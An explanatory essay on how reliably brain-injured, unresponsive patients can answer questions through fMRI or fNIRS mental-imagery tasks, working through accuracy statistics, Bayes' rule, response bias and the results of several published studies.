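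Bedside scales don't help much with this, because they are designed to diagnose the level of consciousness. Aubinet, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Brain, Behavior, and Cognitive Interplay in Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that patients also need neuropsychological tests. They describe one, the Cognitive Assessment by Visual Election, in which the patient chooses by looking, so patients who cannot control their gaze cannot take it.

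Arousal, meaning how awake and alert a patient is, can change within a day or within a scan. Examiners assessed Hampshire's patient on 11 days over four separate weeks. He met the criteria for the vegetative state on nine of those days and might have counted as minimally conscious on the other two. He was taking sedating drugs for muscle stiffness, and he did best when lying flat. A team that relied on his behaviour on one of the nine days would have had no reason to ask him questions.

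Shorter lapses can weaken the signal. If a patient is awake for only two of the five imagery periods, the average signal will be about two-fifths of its normal size, and the analysts may not be able to read it. The sixth scan of the man in the 2010 study may have failed for a reason like this. Repeating the session on another day is the obvious remedy, but each repeat adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers run a test with a 5% false-positive rate ten times and count any success, about 40% of patients who do nothing will have at least one false positive.

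People with memory loss can still remember old facts. A man may know his father's name and the street he grew up on, but forget by the afternoon what a nurse told him that morning. Questions about his childhood will not reveal this loss, so it is better to ask about something he could have learned only since the injury. One patient, whom doctors had considered vegetative for 12 years, correctly identified the name of a support worker he had met after his accident (Graham, 2021, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*).

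### How much a correct answer proves

Graham, a philosopher, argues that following the imagery instructions requires sustained attention, language comprehension, working memory, and the ability to select a response and to decide whether to comply. He infers from the answers of the patient with the support worker that this patient also had a sense of identity (the patient knew his own name), was oriented in time and place (he knew the year and where he was), could form new memories, and had personal preferences (he answered that he enjoyed watching hockey on television).

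The first part of the argument is sound. If an act really requires five abilities, a person who reliably performs it must have had all five at the time. But he needs only enough of each for that act, so a correct answer doesn't show that any of them is intact. For example, keeping "tennis means yes" in mind for five minutes takes some working memory, but a patient could do it with far less than he had before the accident.

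The second part is weaker because each added ability may depend on a single answer. Suppose the patient had forgotten his support worker's name. If he guessed when he heard one, he had an even chance of being right, and his scan would look the same as if he had remembered. His other correct answers make it more likely that the analysts read his scans correctly, but they do not show whether he remembered this name. The researchers would need to ask about the support worker several times, with different names, or about several other things he had learned since the accident.

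Some of the inferences also go beyond what the questions tested. Recognising one's own name is a small part of having a sense of who one is. Liking hockey is a preference, but a man may have kept it from before his injury without thinking about his present life.

### From a father's name to the future

The question "Is your father's name Thomas?" concerns one fact, which the patient learned long before he was hurt. To answer "Do you want to go on with this treatment?" he would have to know that he has had an accident, what the treatment does, what would probably happen without it, and how likely he is to improve. Most of this happened or became relevant only after the injury, so somebody would have to tell him, and he would have to remember it. He would then have to compare a future with the treatment to one without it, having experienced neither.

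Monti and Laureys, who worked on the 2010 study, told Medical Xpress (2010) that it was unclear whether such patients had the mental capacity for complicated questions, such as whether they wished to go on living. Laureys said he was still trying to work out how best to approach the problem. The legal criteria for deciding who may make such a choice require more than a correct yes or no.

Even patients who can speak may answer questions about themselves with little understanding. In a first-person account in Scientific American, the writer asks a brain-injured man whether he is worried. He says he is, but the writer cannot tell whether he means it or is echoing the question. When asked why he is worried, he says once that he doesn't know and another time that it is because he is sick, though he does not know what is wrong with him.

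A patient in a scanner could not echo a question in quite that way. But he could still imagine playing tennis to answer yes without being able to explain what worried him, and the researchers would know only that he had answered yes.

Questioners could learn more by asking the patient other questions with known answers, such as whether he is in hospital, has had an accident, or can walk. They could also tell him something about his condition and ask about it the next day. If he got these questions wrong, he would be in no position to answer one about his treatment. Correct answers would show that he knew the facts, though he might still have little idea what they meant for the years ahead.

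## Testing with known answers, and what an unchecked answer is worth

Researchers can calibrate the method by first asking a patient questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about his family. If he answers nine out of ten correctly, they might expect his answer about pain, which they can't check, to have a nine in ten chance of being right.

Scott Routley, the patient who knew the name of a support worker he had met after his accident, took a test of this kind. Graham lists the questions in Nautilus' *The Ethics of Consciousness Hunting*, and most of them came in opposed pairs. For example, Owen asked Routley whether his name was Scott and whether it was Mike. Routley got them all right. He also answered that he was not in pain, but nobody could check that answer.

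A few questions give only a rough estimate of his accuracy, and no number of questions about his name can show whether he was equally accurate about pain.

### How many correct answers are enough

The 2010 patient gave five correct answers out of five, which a guesser would do with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, about 3%. If his blank sixth scan counts as an error, he got five out of six. A guesser would get at least five out of six with probability 7/64, or about 11%, because six of the 64 possible sequences of right and wrong answers contain exactly one error and one contains none. Scientists usually want a probability below 5% before they rule out chance, so the result meets that standard only if the blank scan doesn't count as an error.

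The fairer figure is 1/32, because the analysts did not know the correct answer when they set the sixth scan aside. Both figures give the probability that a guesser would score so well, not the probability that the man was guessing. Even a guesser would have to imagine tennis or a house clearly, on cue, for five minutes at a time, which an unconscious man would be unlikely to do even once. The evidence that he was trying to answer is therefore stronger than 1/32 suggests.

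The evidence about his accuracy is much weaker. If his true accuracy was *p*, he would get all *n* answers right with probability *pⁿ*. A common lower bound is the accuracy at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty. Setting *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 55% for five answers.

| Correct answers, with no errors | Probability by guessing | Lower bound on accuracy | Time at 5 minutes per answer | Time at 12 minutes per answer |
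|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 55% | 25 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 74% | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| 29 | 1 in 537 million | 90% | 2 hours 25 minutes | 5 hours 48 minutes |

The last column is more realistic. Graham writes that patients who communicated by mental imagery needed about 60 minutes for five answers and were then exhausted. At that rate, 29 answers would take six sessions.

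The lower bound of 55% is pessimistic by design. If we assume beforehand that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after five correct answers out of five, the next has a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of being right. Both figures are reasonable summaries of the same five scans, and the gap between them reflects how little five scans can show. Counting the blank as an error lowers the bound to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

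Requiring 29 correct answers in a row would also exclude patients who communicate well. A patient whose true accuracy was 95% would pass only 23% of the time. Allowing one mistake would exclude fewer of these patients, but each would then need 45 correct answers out of 46 to support the same 90% accuracy.

Healthy people can lie in a scanner for hours, but their average accuracy doesn't fill the gap, because a family needs to know whether the method works for one particular patient. *Retrieving Binary Answers Using Whole-Brain Activity Pattern Classification* describes a method based on attention with which 15 healthy participants gave correct answers 90% of the time, over two questions. Everyone could have been about 90% accurate, or twelve people could have made no mistakes while the other three guessed.

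### What a single yes is worth

Suppose researchers have established that a patient's answers are right 70% of the time. That is often considered the lowest useful accuracy for this kind of interface, according to *The Mind-Writing Pupil*, a paper on a system that reads people's choices from their pupil size. The patient's doctor has found no cause of pain and estimates a 10% chance that the patient is in pain. The researchers ask the patient whether he is in pain, and he answers yes.

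Among 100 patients in the same position, ten would be in pain, and seven of those ten would give an answer that comes out as yes. The other 90 would not be in pain, but 30% of their answers would come out wrong, adding 27 more yeses. Only seven of the 34 yeses would be true, so after a yes, the doctor should put the chance that her patient is in pain at about 21%, up from 10% but still well below 50%.

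This is Bayes' rule. If π is the probability of pain before the answer and *p* is the accuracy, then

P(pain, given a yes) = π*p* / (π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)).

| Accuracy | After a yes, starting from 10% | After a no, starting from 10% | After a yes, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12% | 8% | 55% |
| 70% | 21% | 5% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 1% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% | 99% |

"90% accurate" means that the answer has a 90% chance of being true only in the last column, where yes and no were equally likely before the scan. People tend to assume this is always the case. If the patient's sister had thought pain as likely as not, a yes at 70% accuracy would raise her estimate of the chance of pain to 70%, while the same scan raised the doctor's to 21%. They could end up arguing about the scan when they actually disagree about how likely he was to be in pain before it.

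A 21% chance of pain may still be reason enough to look again for a pressure sore or a badly placed tube, since checking takes little effort. It would be a poor reason for anything drastic. Rafii and Brewer stress that errors in either direction can harm these patients.

The accuracy is also uncertain. After five correct answers out of five, it might be 55% or 86%, so a yes to a question about pain would raise the doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient is in pain from 10% to between 12% and 40%.

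### Asking again

The obvious remedy for an unreliable answer is to repeat the question and go with the majority. If each of five answers has a 70% chance of being right, and errors in one have nothing to do with errors in another, the majority is right when at least three are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

So five scans raise the accuracy from 70% to 84%. Nine raise it to 90%, for 45 minutes of scanning and one answer.

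The majority verdict discards useful information because it treats three yeses out of five the same as five out of five. Under Bayes' rule, each yes multiplies the odds of pain by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each no divides them by 2.33. With three yeses and two noes, the noes cancel two of the yeses, so the doctor's estimate rises from 10% to 21%, as it would after a single scan that gave a yes. Five yeses would raise it to 88%. Researchers who report a majority should therefore also report the count.

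These figures all depend on the errors being independent, and in a patient they often won't be. He may be drowsy for the whole session, or he may keep mishearing the question when it is repeated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he has understood the question backwards, and that the analysts read whatever he means correctly five times in six. A single answer is then still right 70% of the time, but the majority of five is right only 78% of the time, rather than the 84% expected if errors were independent, and more repetition can't raise it above 80%.

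The same problem affects how one counts answers. In the 2010 study, each scan contained five periods of imagery, all in reply to one question. If the man had misremembered the code, he would have got all five periods wrong. Counting his five readable scans as 25 correct answers instead of five would raise the calculated lower bound on his accuracy from 55% to 89%, without adding any information about him.

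### Bits per minute

Engineers who compare brain-computer interfaces often combine accuracy and speed into one figure, the number of bits per minute. One bit is what a perfectly reliable yes or no tells a person who had thought both equally likely. An answer that is right with probability *p* conveys less, namely 1 − H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H(*p*) is the uncertainty left after the answer. It is 0 when the answers are always right and 1 when they are guesses. *Progressive Training for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Gamification and Virtual Reality* gives a version of the formula that also covers interfaces with more than two options and reduces to this one for two options.

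An answer carries about 0.12 bits of information at 70% accuracy and about 0.53 bits at 90%, more than four times as much. This is why engineers will often accept a slower system to get a more accurate one.

If each answer takes a five-minute scan, the rate per minute is the information in one answer divided by five. Imagery transmits 0.024 bits a minute at 70% accuracy and 0.11 at 90%, and a patient who never made a mistake would transmit 0.2. At the pace Graham describes, twelve minutes per answer, the rate at 90% accuracy falls to 0.044. The pupil system in *The Mind-Writing Pupil* reached 2.58 bits a minute with ten participants, who took about 15 seconds for each choice and were right 89% of the time. That is about 24 times the rate of five-minute scans at 90% accuracy.

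Speed does not help much when the answers are often wrong. *Progressive Training for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Gamification and Virtual Reality* describes an earlier experiment in which 15 people controlled an interface by imagining movements. They could have transmitted 4 bits a minute with perfect accuracy, but their accuracy averaged 63% and they transmitted 0.37 bits a minute.

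The formula also gives a patient who is wrong 90% of the time the same 0.53 bits as one who is right 90% of the time. This is mathematically correct, since anyone who knew he was usually wrong could reverse his answers. The woman in New York whose responses came one place late may have been a case like this. But a listener who doesn't know will be misled nine times in ten, so *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* sets the rate to zero for any accuracy at or below chance.

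Bits per minute are useful for choosing between machines, but not much use to a family with one question, who care about the chance that this particular answer is wrong.

### Patients who answer yes too often

The calculations so far have treated yes and no alike. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* lists the conditions for the usual bit-rate formula, including that the user is equally likely to pick each option and that the system is equally accurate for each. These conditions may well not hold for patients. One of the five responders in 2010 produced only the tennis pattern, and other patients may find it the easier of the two. A patient may also tend to agree with whoever is asking.

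A patient's answers might come out as yes 80% of the time, whatever the question. If yes is the correct answer to eight of his ten known-answer questions, he can expect to score 68%, although his answers contain no information. With five correct answers of each kind, he can expect 50%, which is no better than chance. Opposed pairs like Routley's guarantee this balance, since every pair has one yes and one no.

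A milder bias is harder to see. Suppose another patient's yeses come through correctly 95% of the time but his noes only 45% of the time. On a balanced set of questions he averages 70%, the same as an unbiased patient who is right 70% of the time. If the doctor starts with a 10% probability that the true answer is yes, a yes from him raises it only to 16%, because his noes are often misread as yes. A no lowers it to about 1%, because his yeses are rarely misread as no. The bit-rate formula also understates the information in his answers, giving 0.12 bits per answer when the correct figure for a balanced set is 0.17.

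Researchers should therefore publish two accuracies for each patient, one for questions whose true answer is yes and one for questions whose true answer is no. This makes the shortage of data worse, because each accuracy is based on fewer answers. Ten correct answers out of ten support an overall accuracy of at least 74%, but if five of the true answers were yes and five were no, the results support an accuracy of at least 55% for each type of question.

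### What to do with a blank

A patient may also give no readable answer, and somebody has to decide how to count that. If the analysts know the correct answers and can drop scans they find unconvincing, they can turn guesses into a good score without meaning to. A patient who guesses ten times will get six or more right 38% of the time, so six out of ten is weak evidence of communication. If the analysts then discard three of the four wrong scans as too faint to use, his score becomes six out of seven, and a guesser would do that well only 6% of the time.

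The remedy is to fix the threshold for a readable scan before looking at any answers, and to keep the correct answers from the analysts, as in the 2010 study. Researchers can then report how often the patient gave a readable answer and how often the readable answers were right. The man in that study gave readable answers to five of six questions, and all five were right.

Blanks are more troublesome when the question is about pain, because pain may make it harder for a patient to concentrate on imagining tennis. Suppose he gives a readable answer half the time when in pain and 90% of the time when not. If the chance of pain was 30% beforehand, a blank scan should raise it to 68%. Treating the blank as missing data would discard this evidence, and repeating the question until he answers would favour the moments when he is comfortable. These response rates are invented, however, and questions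 about his father's name cannot establish the real ones. A blank after a question about pain is a reason to examine him again at the bedside.

### From facts to feelings

Rafii and Brewer compare the brain activity in these studies to a lever that the patient can pull. The best argument for trusting answers about feelings is that the lever works the same way whatever the patient wants to convey. He imagines tennis for yes whether the question is about his father or his back, and the analysts compare the scan with the same two localizers. If they misread one tennis scan in ten when he answers questions about his father, they should misread about one in ten when he answers questions about his back.

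But the patient also has to reach the right answer in his own mind, and here facts and feelings can differ a great deal. If he does so with probability *a*, and the analysts read what he meant with probability *d*, the answer that comes out is right with probability

*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

The second term covers the cases where he gets it wrong and the analysts' mistake happens to put it right.

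If a man knows the answers to 98% of yes-or-no questions about his family, and analysts read his answers correctly 90% of the time, he will score about 88% on those questions. Suppose someone then asks whether he wants to move to a nursing home nearer his sister, and he has only a hazy idea of what that would involve. If his answer matches what he would want on reflection 70% of the time, the analysts will report his considered wish correctly only 66% of the time. The 88% score is accurate only for the questions about his family.

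A test with known answers can also make a patient seem less reliable than he is. A man with severe memory loss might know only 70% of the facts and score 66%, and a researcher might conclude that his answers about pain could not be trusted. But he doesn't need to remember his childhood to notice that his back hurts. If he is right about his pain 98% of the time, his answers about it will be right 88% of the time. Excluding patients who score poorly on facts may therefore prevent some from reporting pain that they could have told us about.

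Unchecked answers are probably most reliable when the question is about present pain, because the question is short and the patient can notice the pain as he hears it. Even so, "Are you in pain?" doesn't specify how much discomfort counts as a yes, whereas "Is your father's name Alexander?" has a definite answer. Questions about wishes are harder because the patient may not have a settled answer. He may form one only when he hears the question, and form a different one the next day if the wording is slightly gloomier. Repeating the question can test whether his answer is stable, but not whether it is correct.

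The analysts may also read the recordings less accurately when a question is upsetting or complex. A question about dying could upset a patient enough to disrupt his concentration or make him move his head. A long conditional question demands more attention than "Is your name Scott?" Accuracy measured on short, neutral questions would then overstate the reliability of his answer to a long, frightening one.

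Researchers can narrow the gap by choosing known-answer questions that resemble the one they care about. They could match its length and grammar, or ask about sensations they control, such as whether something cold is touching the patient's hand, while a nurse either holds ice against it or doesn't. A patient who answered these correctly would have shown that he could report what he was feeling at that moment, which is much closer to reporting pain than confirming his father's name is. Relatives could also check his answers about some long-held preferences, though they couldn't confirm that he still has them.

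The most direct test needs patients who have a second way of answering. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* describes a patient in intensive care who answered three questions by imagining movement and could answer the same questions with eye movements. Researchers could check such a patient's answer about pain by asking him to confirm it with his eyes. If they did this with many such patients and found the brain answers as accurate on feelings as on facts, there would be some evidence for the analogy with the lever. The result still might not apply to patients with severe brain injuries, who may have difficulty reaching an answer rather than conveying it.

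### Checks on an answer nobody can confirm

When researchers can't verify an answer, one check is to ask the question both ways, as in "Are you in pain?" and "Are you free of pain?" A patient who says yes to everything will give contradictory answers. The two questions must be true opposites. "Are you comfortable?" is not the opposite of "Are you in pain?", because a patient can be uncomfortable without being in pain.

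At 70% accuracy, the two answers will agree 58% of the time. When they agree, they will be right 84% of the time if pain and no pain were equally likely beforehand, which is as accurate as taking the majority of five repeats. The other 42% of the time, the answers will contradict each other and the researchers will have no answer. One consistent pair is also weak evidence that the patient is answering at all, since random guesses would agree half the time.

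Swapping the code, so that imagining the house means yes and imagining tennis means no, reveals a bias towards one pattern. If the patient always imagines tennis, or the analysts' method favours one pattern, the answer to the same question will reverse when the code changes. A patient who agrees with everything will still pass this check, because he will imagine the house once it means yes, but reversing the wording of the question will expose the problem. Swapping also makes the task harder for a patient with a weak memory, who may confuse the two codes.

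A patient's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If a man in pain has the code backwards, he will answer no to "Are you in pain?" and yes to "Are you free of pain?", and the two answers will agree. Only questions about facts already known, such as his father's name, will show that he has swapped yes and no.

If researchers ask him those factual questions first and save the question about pain for the end, he will be most tired when they reach it. The blank scan in the 2010 study was the last of six. Mixing the questions with known answers among the others in random order shows whether he was still answering around the time of the pain question. If the analysts don't know which scan belongs to which question, they can't read the pain scan more hopefully than the rest. Four known answers spread through a session will usually expose a patient who has stopped answering, although chance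 alone would give four correct answers one time in 16. Four are too few to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%.

Calibration also goes out of date. In *Do Patients Thought to Lack Consciousness Retain the Capacity for Internal as Well as External Awareness?*, one patient followed commands in the scanner at one visit and showed no sign of doing so two years later. The change may have come from a dip in arousal or from a lasting change in the patient's condition. Either way, a good score at the first visit would not have shown that an answer at the second was reliable. Repeating the question on another day is a good check on a wish, which ought to last, but a weaker check on pain, because the patient may be in pain one day and not the other.

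None of these checks will detect that a patient consistently misunderstands one question. If he takes "Are you in pain?" to be about grief, he will give the same answer in both wordings, under both codes and on different days, and he will still correctly answer a question about his father's name. Asking where it hurts, one part of the body at a time, might reveal the mistake.

These checks require many scans. Asking one question about pain in two wordings under two codes takes four scans, and adding eight questions with known answers, a modest number, brings the total to twelve. At 70% accuracy, all four pain answers will agree only about a quarter of the time, though if they all mean yes, the doctor who began with a 10% estimate can raise it to 77%. The twelve scans take an hour at five minutes each, or nearly two and a half hours at the pace Graham reports, for patients who were exhausted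 after five answers. The scans must then be repeated on another day.

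## Answering by attention or by blood flow measured at the bedside

Researchers have tried to make answering by blood flow easier for patients by replacing imagined tennis with a simpler task, getting more information from each scan, and measuring at the bedside instead of in a scanner.

### Counting a word

Owen and the neuroscientist Lorina Naci asked patients to listen rather than imagine. In the basic task, as Graham describes it, a voice speaks a target word, such as "yes", among the digits one to nine, and the patient either counts how often it comes up or relaxes and pays no attention. To answer a question, the patient counts "yes" or counts "no". The brain responds more strongly to sounds a person is attending to, so analysts can work out which word the patient was counting. The patient hears both words whichever answer he gives, so the sounds alone can't explain the difference.

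A patient using this method doesn't have to remember that a house stands for no, so he can't reverse his answers by forgetting the code. Answering no takes as much effort as answering yes, as it does with tennis and the house.

The drawback of answering by attention is that it gives up the arbitrary code, which helped make the 2010 answers convincing. Nothing connects the name Alexander with tennis, but "yes" goes naturally with a familiar name. A patient who has just heard his own name might notice "yes" more for a few seconds without having decided anything. That effect seems unlikely to last through a whole scan, so it is a minor concern when a patient gives a run of correct answers, but a larger one when the only evidence is a single yes.

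Naci, Owen and colleagues first tried the method on 15 healthy volunteers and read their answers correctly 90% of the time. Most volunteers needed less than three minutes of scanning per answer.

Naci and Owen then tested three patients, two diagnosed as minimally conscious and one as vegetative, and published the results in 2013 as *Making every word count for nonresponsive patients*. All three followed the instruction to attend to a word. Two of them, one with each diagnosis, also answered biographical questions correctly. The minimally conscious patient had not communicated in repeated bedside examinations, and the other had been in the vegetative state for 12 years. The three were a convenience sample, so their results don't show how many other patients could do this. The neurologist Andrew Goldfine, who reviewed the study for Relias Media, concluded only that such scans may show whether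 some unresponsive patients can hear, understand and respond.

The task is simple to explain but hard to do, because the patient has to monitor a stream of speech continuously and filter out the digits over the noise of the scanner. Graham suggests that someone who can do this may also be capable of more complex thinking. *Do Patients Thought to Lack Consciousness Retain the Capacity for Internal* later used the same eleven words alongside a film. It used the words to test whether patients could follow commands, not to ask them questions.

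### Letting the timing carry the answer

Bettina Sorger, a former nurse who became a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, worked on getting more information from each scan. The blood response is slow but regular, so if a person starts a mental task five seconds later, the whole rise and fall also comes about five seconds later. One task can therefore stand for several answers, depending on when the person starts and stops.

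Sorger, Dahmen and colleagues (2009), in *Another kind of 'BOLD Response'*, used this to offer four options instead of two. A localizer scan first showed which brain regions responded when each volunteer imagined a movement, did mental arithmetic or spoke silently. The researchers kept the two tasks with the clearest responses. The volunteer then read a question such as "Which fruit do you like most?" and chose one of four answers, A to D. A display highlighted the letters at different times within a 20-second period, and the volunteer performed the task assigned to the chosen letter for as long as it was lit. To answer A, for example, the volunteer might imagine a movement for the first ten seconds and then stop.

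The activity for any two answers differed in at least two of three ways: where it arose, when it began and when it ended. A computer compared the recording with a model curve for each answer and chose the closest match. The procedure took one minute, with no repeats.

Eight healthy volunteers gave 39 answers this way, and the computer read 37 of them correctly (95%). Guessing would have got about a quarter right. Five of the eight had little or no experience of being scanned, and they practised for about ten minutes beforehand.

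In one of the two mistakes, the volunteer had moved their head, and a better correction for movement later recovered the right answer. In the other, the best match had a correlation of only 0.06, while the same person's other answers averaged 0.76. The researchers think the volunteer did the task incorrectly. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.19 would have left both questions unanswered and kept all 37 correct answers, although such a threshold is easy to find after seeing the results. A second-best match that is close to the best can also be a warning. For one correct answer, the two correlations were 0.82 and 0.81.

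The check on these answers was slightly weak. After each scan, an experimenter told the volunteer over the intercom which answer the computer had decoded, but volunteers didn't report their real answers until they filled in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Someone unsure between apples and pears might have accepted the computer's answer. Two volunteers did report errors, so they weren't simply agreeing out of politeness.

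With four options, a patient in pain could pick out the part of the body that hurts without going through a list of yes-or-no questions. Four options also make it easier to rule out guessing, since a guesser would get five questions in a row right only one time in 1,024, compared with one in 32 for yes-or-no questions.

But encoding the answer in timing is risky for brain-injured patients. The stroke patient in New York whose responses came one place late would have consistently chosen the wrong letter. In the tennis-and-house code, a delay of several seconds weakens the match but doesn't turn a yes into a no. Sorger's display also requires good vision and a steady gaze, which many of these patients lack.

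Sorger and her colleagues later extended the idea to the whole alphabet, as Scientific American's *New Brain-Machine Spelling Device Could Help the Paralyzed Communicate* reported in 2012. Combining three tasks with nine timing patterns gave 27 characters, for the 26 letters and a space. Doing mental arithmetic for ten seconds after a 20-second delay meant O, and continuing for 30 seconds meant Q. Six healthy volunteers, most with an hour's training, spelled with 82% accuracy at about 50 seconds a letter.

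One of them, asked about a recent holiday, spelled INDCNERCA. Three of the nine letters are wrong, but a reader who knows the question can still guess Indonesia. A word can be recognizable despite a few errors, whereas nothing in a single yes shows whether it is correct. Spelling is slow, since nine letters at that speed take seven and a half minutes, and the patient must be able to spell.

### What the light can reach

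Unlike the methods above, fNIRS doesn't require a scanner. Kazazian, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* that a device using at least two wavelengths of light can estimate changes in oxygen-rich and oxygen-depleted blood separately. The light scatters as it travels, and some of it follows a banana-shaped path into the brain and back to a detector. That path reaches the cortex when the light source and detector are about three centimetres apart, but the light mostly stays in the scalp when they are less than a centimetre apart.

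The short path is useful because blood flow in the scalp also changes with heart rate and breathing. Analysts can subtract the scalp signal from the deeper one, but some interference remains.

The light used in fNIRS reaches an average depth of only about 1.5 centimetres. It can detect the response to imagined tennis in the supplementary motor area, but the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to the imagined walk, is too deep. The 2010 code used both tasks, so researchers using fNIRS can either look for the walk in the parietal cortex, which is nearer the surface, or replace it with rest as the signal for no. Most fNIRS studies of yes-or-no answers have used rest.

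Other obstacles depend on the patient. Thick hair can keep the sensors off the skin, and the melanin in darker skin absorbs some of the light, though more sensitive detectors reduce this problem. A missing piece of skull, a drain, or a pool of blood under the skull can rule out or distort the measurement. But fNIRS is quiet, works with patients who have metal implants or are on a ventilator, and is less affected by blinking and swallowing than fMRI or EEG. Preparing and fitting the cap takes 20 to 40 minutes.

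### A man with Guillain-Barré syndrome

In 2017 a group that included Owen tried fNIRS on a 75-year-old man in intensive care in London, Ontario. He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. It had left him on a ventilator and able to move only his eyes, by a few millimetres. Before the paralysis became so severe, he had asked the staff not to sedate him. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* reports that he had no training in the method.

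The researchers used a more elaborate form of fNIRS that sends out very short pulses of light and times their return. Light that comes back later has probably travelled deeper, so the timing helps distinguish brain signals from scalp signals. In healthy people, the method had detected imagined tennis with 93% sensitivity relative to fMRI, compared with 64% for measuring only how much light came back.

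The man first imagined tennis on command, and one of the four sensors showed activity. The researchers adjusted the sensors, then asked him to confirm his last name and to answer whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe. They told him to imagine tennis for yes and stay relaxed for no. They repeated each question five times, with 30 seconds for the answer and 30 seconds of rest. Each question took five and a half minutes in total. The recordings indicated yes for his name, no for pain and yes for feeling safe. When asked again immediately afterwards, he gave the same three answers with his eyes, moving them vertically for yes and horizontally for no while someone held his eyelids open.

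This is a rare case in which researchers could compare a brain answer about pain with another answer from the same person. Guessing would match all three answers one time in eight, but the signals for the two yeses were much clearer than that figure suggests, about as strong as those of healthy volunteers. The eye movements are a good but imperfect check, because they had been inconsistent in the days before.

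The "no" is weaker evidence, because sleep or severe pain could have produced the same recording as deliberate rest. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested giving "no" its own mental task. To avoid tiring him, they had left out a question with a false name, to which they knew the correct answer was "no." Their only "no" was therefore his answer about pain, which they could not have confirmed without his eyes.

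The rule for a yes was also lenient, since activity at any one of the four sensors was enough. If each sensor gave a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, a man at rest would be recorded as answering yes about 19% of the time. The program that looked for activity had been 80% accurate on 20 earlier recordings from healthy people, but 15 of them contained imagery, so a program that always reported imagery would have scored 75%. The man's own clear signals are better evidence than the program's accuracy on those recordings.

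He also had an undamaged brain, as far as anyone knew, so his success may not carry over to patients with severe brain injuries.

### Healthy volunteers with light sensors

Nagels-Coune, Benitez-Andonegui and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, used a separate mental task for "no". To answer a question, eighteen healthy people either imagined drawing shapes when they heard "yes" or imagined walking through their home when they heard "no". They did this five times for each of six questions. The true answer was yes for three of the questions and no for the other three. The cap held only nine lamps and detectors.

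Measurements of oxygen-rich blood gave the right answer 72 times out of 108 (66.67%), which is well above chance. Measurements of oxygen-depleted blood gave the right answer 63 times out of 108 (58.33%). Guessing would produce 63 or more right answers about one time in 20.

The method worked for some volunteers and not for others, which the averages don't show. Half of the 18 volunteers got at least five of six answers right with one signal or the other, and four got all six. Choosing the better signal afterwards inflates these scores, but even if the two signals were independent, only about four of 18 people would get at least five right this way by guessing.

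A second study from the same laboratory got better results with more answer options. Nagels-Coune, Riecke and colleagues (2021), in *See, Hear, or Feel*, asked six healthy women questions with four possible answers, such as which country they were born in. Each option had its own ten-second period, and the participant imagined drawing during the period for her answer. A single run through the options gave the right answer 62.5% of the time. Combining four runs raised this to 85.19%, and each question took just over six minutes. The experimenters kept the true answers in a sealed envelope until they had analysed the data.

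The single-run figure can be compared fairly directly with results from the scanner. Sorger's fMRI volunteers also had four options and one minute, and the computer read 95% of their answers correctly. The equipment may not account for the whole gap, because the fMRI code used two tasks and this one used only one. Still, accuracy clearly drops outside the scanner, and repetition makes up only part of the loss.

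Accuracy was 86% on the first two of three consecutive days and 83% on the third, which is encouraging for repeated sessions with a patient. When an experimenter instead touched a different finger for each option, participants were right 89% of the time. Touch might suit a patient who can't see the options or loses track of spoken ones, but she would still have to hear the question and remember which finger stood for which option.

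Two of the six women took the test in a noisy university cafeteria and got the best scores, 100% and 94%. Both had used brain-computer interfaces more than ten times before, so their scores are more likely due to practice than to the setting. Their results still show that fNIRS can work outside a quiet, dark room.

| Method | Equipment | Time per question | Accuracy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
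| Tennis or house (2010) | fMRI | 5 minutes | 5 of 5 readable answers from one patient | 1 questioned |
| Counting "yes" or "no" (2013) | fMRI | Under 3 minutes for most volunteers | 90% in 15 volunteers | 3 tested, 2 answered |
| Two tasks with timing, four options (2009) | fMRI and a screen | 1 minute | 95% in 8 volunteers | None |
| Tennis or rest (2017) | fNIRS | 5½ minutes | 3 of 3 answers from one patient | 1, locked in |
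| Drawing or walking, with timing (2020) | fNIRS | Ten 10-second answer periods, plus rests | 67% or 58% in 18 volunteers | None |
| Drawing with timing, four options (2021) | fNIRS | 6 minutes | 85% in 6 volunteers | None |

Accuracies for healthy people vary widely between laboratories. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, a 2021 review, gives a range of 63% to 98%.

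### Light sensors and brain-injured patients

Outside ALS, where claims for fNIRS were later seriously disputed, most work with patients has tested whether they follow commands. Kazazian and colleagues report that 8 of 32 intensive-care patients with recent brain injuries responded to an instruction to imagine playing tennis, although none of them followed commands at the bedside. In the largest such study, 7 of 50 patients with long-standing conditions and no behavioural response to commands showed signs of imagining a movement.

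The same large study estimated that fNIRS correctly gave a negative result for 37 of 44 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside. That estimate counts the other seven results as errors, but they apparently came from the same seven patients whom the study presents as covertly aware. The recordings alone can't establish which description is right. The seven were more likely than the others to have a good outcome at six months, which is some reason to think that at least a few of them were aware.

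Different analyses of the same patients can also give different results. In a study of six patients, one method detected command following in three and another in four, but both detected it in only two patients. fMRI confirmed command following in those two.

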